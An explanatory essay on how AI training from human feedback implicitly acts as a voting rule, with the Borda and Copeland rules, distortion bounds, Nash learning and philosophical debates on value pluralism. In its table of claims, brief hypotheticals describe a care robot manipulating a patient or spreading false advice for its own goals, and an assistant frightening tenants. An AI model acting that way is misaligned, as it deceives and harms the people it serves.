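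The disadvantage of a median is that it ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, a minority strongly disliked long answers and the majority mildly liked them. The average weight on length was negative, but the median is positive, so using it would favour long answers.

People who know that an AI system is learning from their actions can act strategically, just as they can lie when asked what they want. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that watches several people act and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. A later theorem of Gibbard's applies to these people's actions just as it does to votes. The researchers also showed that, for a common type of inverse reinforcement learning, a computer can quickly calculate how someone should exaggerate. They mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016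 to learn from Twitter users, who taught it within 24 hours to make racist remarks.

Behaviour differs from voting because it has consequences of its own. A flatmate who sets the heating to 26°C to influence the system has to sit in a hot room. Fickinger and colleagues use a number, β, to measure how much people care about the direct results of their actions compared with what the robot does later. If β is large enough, honest behaviour is best under any rule, because people would lose more by acting dishonestly than they could gain. Smaller values also help. In a vote between three people over three options, raising β from 0 to 1 reduced the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

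That protection is weak when the system's later decisions matter much more than the behaviour it observes. If it watches the flatmates for a week and then controls the heating for ten years, a flatmate has good reason to put up with a few uncomfortable evenings to get their way. Clicking on a preferred answer takes almost no effort, so it gives little protection. A developer could use records of behaviour from before anyone knew that an AI system would learn from them, but people may not have agreed to that use, and they may behave differently once they find out.

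## The voting rule hidden in AI training from human feedback

Developers who train a chatbot on many people's choices usually treat those choices as noisy measurements of one thing, how good each answer is. When people want different things, training still combines their choices into a single set of scores, so it acts as a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. Under ideal conditions, that rule is the Borda count, a points-based voting method.

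### How comparisons train a chatbot

The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many prompts.
2. The developer trains a reward model to give each answer y a score, r(y), that fits those choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before.

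The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model. If an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, that comparison adds

log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

to the *loss*, the total that training tries to make as small as possible. A comparison adds 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred answer is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

In the third step, as Halpern and colleagues explain, ideal training multiplies the chance of writing each answer by a factor proportional to e^(k·r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and k measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies its chance relative to the other by 2.7 if k is 1, and by 148 if k is 5. Small differences in the scores can therefore greatly change what the chatbot writes.

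*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a popular method that fits the language model's own probabilities to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, it ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, so dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the voting rule.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take a single prompt, and suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer any score. Let P be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z, and let σ(r(y) − r(z)) be the share that the reward model predicts. Raising y's score slightly reduces the loss from people who picked y, at a rate of 1 − σ, and increases the loss from people who picked z, at a rate of σ. The net effect is

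(1 − P)σ − P(1 − σ) = σ − P.

When the loss is as small as possible, these effects must cancel out over all the answers z that y might face. So for every answer y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P.

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, its average share of votes against a randomly drawn answer. The left-hand side rises with r(y) in the same way for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

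Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

On average, A gets 60% of the votes against the other two answers, B gets 70% and C gets 20%, so Borda picks B. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. If the chatbot started by writing each answer equally often, training with k = 5 would make it write B 82% of the time and A 18%.

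Majority comparisons pick A, which beats both of the others by 60% to 40%. Borda also picks A if we remove C, because only the comparison between A and B is left. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed, so Borda violates Arrow's independence condition.

B is a reasonable choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over a narrower majority, and mention the old criticism that it rewards blandness. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but Borda picks medium. A medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, but hard optimisation can still make a model produce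 medium summaries routinely.

The winner also depends on which answers the developer samples. In the example with A, B and C, B's Borda score exceeds A's only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Adding annotators would not change this threshold. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

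Public rankings of chatbots can have the same problem. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes, and it deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025, *Distortion of AI Alignment*).

### Majority labels change the rule

Some developers collect several opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do this and treat the minority's votes as noise. In the example, B would then beat C every time in the training data, and A would beat both every time, so A would get the highest score.

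Training on majority labels follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. (The developer also has to penalise large scores, because with such one-sided data the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart.) Copeland treats a 51% majority like a 99% one, so it discards the margins that made Borda choose B. This seemingly routine way of cleaning data can therefore change which answer a chatbot learns to give. If only one annotator sees each pair, there is no majority to take and the rule stays close to Borda.

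### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the sample contains four wordings of A and one each of B and C. C now makes up only a sixth of the answers, so A overtakes B. A would also overtake B if the sample instead contained four wordings of B and one each of A and C, so repeating B makes it lose.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that standard reward training has this weakness even with unlimited data. They also tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance had the highest average score at first, but descriptions of art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

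Their remedy represents each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together, and gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. In one illustration, an answer has a weight of 0.375. After they add a close copy, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is only slightly more than the original had alone, and each of the other answers loses less than 0.04. Procaccia and colleagues proved that scores trained with these weights barely change when someone adds a near-duplicate, as long as people have similar opinions of similar answers. In the Paris test, the scores stayed roughly the same.

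Somebody still has to decide which answers count as similar. A computer may classify two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" as near-duplicates, even though the difference matters to a patient. The Paris test was also a single constructed case, so it doesn't show how often duplicates distort real training.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference between two answers. Real reward models can, because they calculate scores from an answer's features instead of setting each answer's score independently. A change that improves the fit for one pair of answers therefore also affects others.

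Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. In their counterexample, answers have two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Sixty per cent of people like both equally, while the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
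|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The scores that best fit these votes put B halfway between A and C. The three are evenly spaced in detail but not in warmth, so the best fit puts a positive weight on detail and none on warmth.

If each answer also has a near-twin with 0.001 less detail and 0.002 more warmth, everyone prefers the twin. The majority gains more from the added warmth than it loses from the missing detail, and the minority prefers less detail. But comparisons between an answer and its twin hardly affect the fit, so the weight on warmth stays close to zero. The reward model therefore gives each twin a lower score than the original.

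The proof covers a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Ge and colleagues also show that any linear rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, so majority labels would not solve the problem. They designed a modified Copeland rule that respects every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another algorithm that sometimes broke unanimity, but less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model, on both artificial and real data.

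A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on its parameters. In each case, they fix the model's size first and then construct answers on which it fails. Companies' reward models are far larger, and developers usually train the features as well as the weights, so these proofs don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

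Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, because a reward model could prefer an answer that is worse by every principle. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimous preferences if the vectors between compared answers in the feature space are equally long and point evenly in every direction. A developer might therefore reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully, without a new training method.

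### How much welfare can be lost

Comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, so a trained chatbot can give people much less utility on average than it could have. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss with *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility that was possible.

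They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means more consistent choices. They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. The Borda count can do worse, but never worse than D².

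| β | Chance of choosing correctly when the gap is 1 | Unavoidable distortion, D | Upper limit for Borda, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent people can end up worse off because hesitation reveals how much people care. When people always pick their favourite, their choices don't show how strongly each of them prefers it.

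The proof uses a group in which every comparison ends in a tie. It has 1,000 people, with β = 5. About 25 of them give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 975 give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. The minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's faint one in the votes, so the votes don't distinguish the special answer from the rest. But its total utility is about 25, compared with about 10 for any other answer. If there are many answers, a method that can't tell them apart will almost always miss the special one.

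For large β, Borda's worst case is at least about twice the unavoidable distortion. The penalty in the third step of RLHF can make the distortion much larger if the comparisons involve answers that the language model rarely writes. Suppose β is 10, and almost everyone gives answer C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. One person in 5,000 gives B a utility of 1 and both A and C 0. Nearly all the comparisons are against C, and B wins slightly more of these than A does because of the few people who prefer B. B therefore gets a higher score than A. If the penalty prevents the language model from writing C, the model learns to write B, although A's average utility is about 500 times higher.

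In cases like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which answers to pair. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be this large when the compared answers come from the starting language model. Until this is known, developers have good reason to collect comparisons that way.

### Training towards a maximal lottery

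A *maximal lottery* chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would win more than half its comparisons against the lottery's picks. Suppose the residents of a building can buy one thing for their common room, and 60% prefer a heater to a sofa, 70% prefer a sofa to a desk, and 60% prefer a desk to a heater. The maximal lottery picks the heater half the time and the sofa and desk a quarter of the time each. Any fixed choice would win, on average, exactly half the votes against the lottery's pick.

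If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. With the 60% and 40% groups from earlier, it would pick A every time.

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses this idea to train a chatbot. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, instead of giving each answer a score. The chatbot is then trained to write answers that people would prefer to those from other versions of itself. The aim is a chatbot that no allowed alternative would beat more than half the time. As in RLHF, training usually penalises moving too far from the starting model.

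Gölz and colleagues proved that this method's distortion is at most D, the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Let U(x) be the average utility of an answer, or of a chatbot's answers. The S-shaped curve σ lies between two straight lines, which gives

(share who prefer x to y) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Let x be the Nash-trained chatbot and y the allowed chatbot with the highest average utility. Since x wins at least half the time, the right-hand side can't be negative, so U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. The guarantee holds for any starting model, any strength of penalty and any way of sampling pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing and there is enough data.

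The method has several drawbacks. The same question may get different answers on different days. Training against an opponent that keeps changing is more complicated than training towards fixed scores. Exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates still can. In a simple majority vote, the method also follows the majority even if the minority cares far more.

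The guarantee also covers only the average over everyone, so a particular group may do much worse. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend it to every group on a list chosen in advance, including overlapping groups. Their chatbot can answer people differently depending on which groups they belong to, so a developer must know each user's groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

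### What changed when researchers varied the training

All these results are theoretical. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how such choices affect real language models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases.

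Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a type of regression that usually measures odds, so they probably don't mean that the average rating differed by that much.

The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The choice of raters had a modest effect. Training on women's ratings rather than men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046.

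Technical choices often had larger effects. The table shows how much the models' toxicity changed from before this training, so more negative numbers mean less toxicity.

| What the researchers varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
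| | Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| | Keep only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |
| Training method | DPO | −0.159 |
| | GRPO | −0.020 |

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the language model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers compared it with DPO when training for both emotional awareness and low toxicity. DPO also raised emotional awareness more, by 0.084 compared with 0.029 for GRPO.

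Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, since each answer had about three ratings and a majority vote reduces them to one. There were even fewer unanimous ratings, which could explain why they worked so badly. The averaging result is better evidence for their conclusion, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer yet did nearly as well as keeping them all. This suggests that majority labels discard useful information.

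A model can become less toxic without representing people fairly. The study measured whether the models became less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard, but didn't measure whether the people who had provided the ratings were happier with the results.

### Following a random annotator

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that repeatedly chooses between two options, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' known features. They prove that, under these assumptions, ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons gives every person the same expected utility as picking a random annotator for each question and choosing what that annotator would choose.

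This follows from the same balancing of predicted and actual votes that produces the Borda count. Suppose the system has to choose between two of the answers A, B and C, and each pair comes up equally often. A random annotator would choose A in 40% of cases, B in 47% and C in 13%. The reward model's predictions give the same totals, even though the predicted rate of choosing A over B is 42% and the annotators' actual rate is 60%. The totals match only if the mix of questions is the same in training and use, and the system chooses each answer with the probability the reward model predicts. A chatbot trained to pick the highest-scoring answer every time would always choose B over A.

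Following a randomly chosen person's preference is a voting rule called *random dictatorship*. Nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, because their answer matters only when the system picks them. Pooled training shares this property if annotators always choose the option they prefer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to random dictatorship because the rule uses chance.

The disadvantage of random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one randomly chosen person, is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 people prefer "yes" by 1 unit and 40 prefer "no" by 2, always choosing "no" makes the group 10 units better off in total than tossing a coin, while random dictatorship leaves it 2 units worse off on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain over a coin toss. This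 doesn't contradict the limits on distortion, which apply when utility is measured from zero rather than from a coin toss and nobody's utility exceeds 1.

They also show how a developer can limit harm by maximising total utility on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor, such as how well each person would do under a coin toss. In effect, this gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

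The researchers tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Some people did worse than under a coin toss whether the system maximised total utility, used pooled training or followed a random person. With a floor, nobody fell below it, but average utility dropped as the floor rose, mainly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate. In this dataset and three others, about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, following a random person lost only a limited part of the possible gain.

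These comparisons depend on how the researchers measured utility. They estimated it from each person's choices with a Bradley–Terry model, in which someone who chooses consistently can appear to have strong preferences even if they are weak. They also described chatbot answers with only 15 features, so someone who cares about a different feature could fall below the floor without anyone noticing.

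Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors and decide how much each person counts. Developers already make the second decision when they recruit annotators. If 70% of the annotators are under 30, pooled training has the same effect as letting someone under 30 decide 70% of the questions.

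## Should conflicting values be combined at all?

A developer can always calculate a combined score from conflicting preferences, but the score may not be a good guide to action. It works best if people's values fit on a common scale, and some philosophers doubt that they always do. Others question whether an AI system should follow people's preferences at all, since some preferences are cruel or rest on false beliefs.

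### Real goods that conflict

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin did much to popularise it, and in the 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* he attacked the belief that all good things must ultimately be compatible. A society may be right to give up some liberty to reduce misery, but it has still lost liberty, and calling the result a higher kind of freedom hides that loss.

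Monists think there is one basic value, such as human well-being, and that liberty and equality matter only as far as they contribute to it. If monists are right, we can compare liberty and equality by how much each contributes to that value. Pluralists can reply that well-being has several parts too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that if a good life includes health, education and happiness, one person's interests can conflict, so telling an AI assistant to serve the user's interests doesn't settle what it should do.

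Having several values doesn't by itself rule out a common scale. The Swiss train passengers, for example, traded comfort against money without much trouble. Pluralists need a further argument to show that some options can't be placed on a single scale.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose Ana can become an accountant or a skydiving instructor. She has thought hard about both jobs and doesn't believe that either is better. If they were exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better choice. The accountancy firm now offers another £500 a year. Ana thinks this is better than the firm's first offer, but she still doesn't think it is better than skydiving. The original jobs were therefore not equal. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

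No single score can represent Ana's judgements. Let u be a score that is higher for better options and the same for equally good ones. Neither original job is better, so

u(accounting) = u(skydiving).

The pay rise is an improvement, so

u(accounting + £500) > u(accounting) = u(skydiving).

This makes the better-paid accounting job better than skydiving, which Ana denies.

A reward model would give her a ranking anyway. Suppose she has to choose many times. She picks skydiving over accounting half the time, with or without the pay rise, and always picks the better-paid accounting job over the other. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would put skydiving halfway between the two accounting jobs. It would predict that she picks the better-paid job over skydiving 68% of the time, and skydiving over the worse-paid job equally often.

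Keeping the values separate works better:

| | Security | Excitement | Total if security has a weight of 0.4 | Total if security has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Accounting + £500 | 6.5 | 3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Skydiving | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

If Ana finds every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, the pay rise is an improvement at all of them, but the choice between accounting and skydiving depends on which one she uses.

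A cruder remedy is to give each job a range of scores and call one job better only if its whole range is higher. But if the pay rise moves accounting from 40–60 to 41–61, the ranges overlap, so accounting with the rise no longer counts as better than accounting without it. Chang's later paper *Parity, interval value, and choice* includes a mathematical proof that ranges of this general kind cannot represent such cases.

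### Vagueness, ignorance or a fourth relation

Monists can reply that one job really is better but Ana doesn't know which, because she can't foresee how either career would turn out, and £500 is too little to overcome her doubts. Her choices can't refute this, because in Xing's model of limited attention, someone with a precise ranking would choose as Ana does if the pay rise was obvious and the difference between the careers was hard to see.

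Pluralists answer with cases where ignorance is less plausible, such as judging whether a cup of coffee tastes better to you than a cup of tea. You have tasted both, and nobody knows better how they taste to you. A slightly more fragrant tea might taste better than the first tea without tasting better than the coffee.

A second reply is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and the comparison between Ana's careers may be borderline in the same way. Pluralists answer that we can settle whether a borderline man counts as bald by choosing a definition, which leaves nothing to wonder about, but Ana wouldn't think a definition had settled which career was better. This answer is reasonable but not decisive, since she may keep wondering only because so much is at stake.

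Pluralists also disagree with each other. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that options like these are *incomparable*. Chang thinks we can compare them, but that they are *on a par*, a fourth relation different from better, worse and equal. The argument that they are comparable starts with a terrible skydiving job, unpaid and with faulty parachutes. Accounting is clearly better. A series of tiny improvements then turns the terrible job into the one Ana was offered. If no tiny improvement can make two comparable jobs incomparable, accounting and the skydiving job Ana was offered must be comparable.

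Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument resembles an ancient puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. "Comparable" may be vague, as "heap" is, and Elson argues that Chang's defence addresses only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. *Parity and Comparability* also criticises the assumption about tiny steps.

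An AI careers adviser needn't settle this dispute. It could give Ana more information and see whether she reaches a view. If she doesn't, it has little reason to decide her career on the basis of £500. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend that an assistant help people understand such choices without pretending to know which option is best. They accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade one value against another. But Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities works only if everyone can rank all the options, so it doesn't apply to a group that includes Ana.

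### What a lasting disagreement is evidence of

Two people can also weigh things of real value differently without either being mistaken, but that doesn't mean every disagreement is free of mistakes.

Suppose a woman with dementia asks her care robot every evening when her husband, who died years ago, will be home. Out of 100 people, 60 think the robot should tell a comforting lie and 40 think it should gently tell her the truth. The split remains after researchers check for careless answers, misunderstandings, differences in circumstances and people influencing each other. Both sides are defending something of value. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that honesty always counts in favour of an act, but that kindness can sometimes justify dishonesty.

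What the split shows depends on *metaethics*, the study of what moral judgements are about and whether they can be true.

| View | What makes a moral judgement right | What the split suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion | Some people may be mistaken |
| Relativism | The standards of a person or culture | Each side may be right by its own standards |
| Constructivism | What people would accept under a suitable procedure | Nobody knows the answer until the procedure has been carried out or worked through |

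If moral realism is true, an AI system can treat people's judgements as evidence, as in Condorcet's theorem. But people from one culture may share a bias, in which case the majority can easily be wrong and asking more people from that culture won't help. The system would learn more from people with different backgrounds, or from those who have cared for someone with dementia. It should also consider that both answers may be permissible, and that the only mistake would then be to insist on one of them.

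If relativism is true, the system should learn two standards and not treat the smaller group as a source of error. Learning both is enough to describe the disagreement, or to predict what each side would say about a new case, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do when the woman's two daughters disagree. Relativism doesn't imply that the robot should treat both standards equally, either, since equal treatment is itself a moral principle that conflicts with some standards.

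Constructivists would look for a suitable procedure for choosing principles. The best known is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies to principles for AI. For example, people might choose a rule for care robots without knowing whether they will be the patient, the patient's daughter or a nurse. What they accept under these conditions would matter more than their current disagreement.

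A veil of ignorance may also hide important information. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, reviews this criticism, including the worry that asking people to forget their race also asks them to forget what racism has done to them. Rich people who try to reason impartially still have a lifetime of experience of being rich. Agreement is not guaranteed either. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* questions the assumption that rational discussion leads people to agree, because cultures also change for reasons that have little to do with argument. Constructivists then have to say whether lasting disagreement means that there is no right answer, or only that the procedure was poor.

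### From what people value to what should be done

If 60% of people want the robot to lie, it doesn't follow that the robot should lie. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "the robot should do what most people want", and a survey can't establish that premise. If 80% of people said they believed in majority rule, that would be one more fact about what people think, and we would still need a reason to act on it.

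Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs normative assumptions even to work out what someone wants. Acting on the answer requires a further assumption, and each metaethical view suggests a different one. A realist might say that people's judgements are a reliable guide to the moral facts, a relativist that the robot should follow the patient's own standards, and a constructivist that agreement behind a veil of ignorance makes a rule right.

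Someone who disagrees with an AI system's moral judgement could have two kinds of reason to accept it. The system might be more likely to be right, or a legitimate process might have given it the authority to decide. In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov conclude that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles provide neither kind of reason where people reasonably disagree.

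### Combined preferences as the target

Developers need a target for their systems and can't wait for philosophers to agree about metaethics. Combining people's preferences is attractive because it relies on their own views about their lives. But at least three kinds of preference cause problems for this approach.

*Uninformed* preferences rest on false beliefs. Ben wants to use an old gas heater because he doesn't know it leaks carbon monoxide. Here the system can aim for what he would want if he knew the facts.

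*Adapted* preferences have adjusted to what is available. A tenant who has spent years in a cold room may say that 15°C is fine, even after learning all the facts. Some adaptation is harmless or even wise, as when someone comes to enjoy a simple life. Asking what a person would want if they were informed doesn't show whether an adaptation is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note a similar difficulty when people's values change through upbringing, habit or a new way of life, because their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones.

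*Hostile* preferences are preferences for harm to others. If nine tenants each gain 1 unit of utility when the house chatbot mocks the tenth tenant's accent, and the tenth loses 8, the mockery raises total utility by 1. Even Harsanyi wanted to exclude malicious preferences from the sum.

The most serious objection to using preferences as the target is that developers who correct some preferences and exclude others are relying on a standard that doesn't come from the preferences themselves. As Neuman points out, a discriminatory policy may be very popular without being just.

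Defenders can reply that a short list of corrections, such as fixing factual mistakes and excluding malice, is safer than letting someone decide freely what is good for everyone else. They would then respect whatever preferences remain. This is a good reason to keep the list short, but people will disagree about what belongs on it. For example, many would call the tenants' wish to mock malicious, while the tenants might call it humour.

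Developers also have to know what kind of preference they have collected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. The answers may accurately reflect how much users would enjoy it, but they don't show whether users think, all things considered, that a chatbot should do this. The researchers still see preferences as useful evidence of people's values and reasons, but they object to treating preferences as the final target.

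### Standards suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards that suit their roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people.

In their view, training already works partly like this. When annotators judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, they are usually assessing how well each answer meets a standard, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Someone who enjoys rude jokes can still recognise that a customer-service chatbot shouldn't tell them.

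A role can be a bad one, though. An assistant may meet a landlord's idea of good service by frightening tenants into leaving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone affected, including the tenants, to negotiate the standards. The strongest objection to this proposal is that people may never agree.

They reply that systems could follow standards that people *would* agree to, even if no negotiation takes place. They add that people who disagree can each use their own system when it hardly affects anyone else, and that it should be easier to agree on a few minimum standards than on a single scale for ranking every possible outcome.

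The second reply works well for a writing assistant but not for the care robot, because the daughters have only one mother and the robot must either lie to her or not. The first reply is also weak here, since each daughter may expect a fair negotiation to favour her own view. The third is the most convincing, because the daughters could probably agree that the robot must not frighten their mother or deceive her about her money. This would settle a good deal even if they never agreed about her husband.

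### Treating people's claims fairly

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept, without first settling which moral theory is true. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this idea. It argues that two popular alignment targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and don't give the people affected a justification they could accept. It proposes using principles that come from a fair process instead.

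A *claim* is something that a person is owed, which may differ from what they want. A patient has a claim to privacy even if she has never thought about it, and her neighbours have no claim to hear her secrets, however curious they are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* considers the claims of users, developers and society, and lists ways in which a system can favour one party too much. The examples here apply its list to the care robot:

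| Favoured party | Party that loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | User | The robot manipulates the patient to achieve a goal of its own |
| AI system | Society | It spreads false health advice to achieve that goal |
| User | Society | It helps the patient's family jump a hospital queue |
| Developer | User | It talks the patient into buying the company's products |
| Developer | Society | The company saves money by releasing an unsafe robot |
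| Society | User | It reports private conversations to the police as a matter of routine |

A system can also fail by harming users or society without benefiting anyone. Some claims may be rights, which a system should respect without weighing them against other people's wishes. For example, a system should not publish a patient's medical records, however many curious neighbours want to read them.

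Other claims do need weighing, and people disagree about how. Suppose two patients need the only available robot, and one has a claim twice as strong as the other's. If every hospital gives its robot to the patient with the stronger claim, people with slightly weaker claims never get one. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness. A lottery could give the two patients chances of two-thirds and one-third. Someone who cares mainly about meeting the greatest need would reject the lottery and give the robot to the patient with the stronger claim.

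The strongest objection to fair principles is therefore that people also disagree about what is fair. We need some idea of fairness to choose a fair process, and trying to choose that idea by a fair process starts the same argument again. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* adds the practical difficulty that, even after people agree on a list of principles, it may be unclear whether an AI system is following one of them, or what it should do when two conflict. For example, "be honest" and "be kind" would not settle what the care robot should do.

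Defenders can reply that every target depends on some disputable starting point, such as the choice of a rule for combining preferences, and that principles at least make the dispute visible. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* argues that people can understand and evaluate a principle more easily than a dataset of thousands of individual choices. Researchers can also test the principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) assesses them for qualities such as clarity, coherence and fairness, drawing on Rawls's idea that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone under its authority. A daughter who loses the argument about the comforting lie could then see which principle decided it and challenge that principle, which she couldn't do with a reward model's score.

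### Whose judgements count

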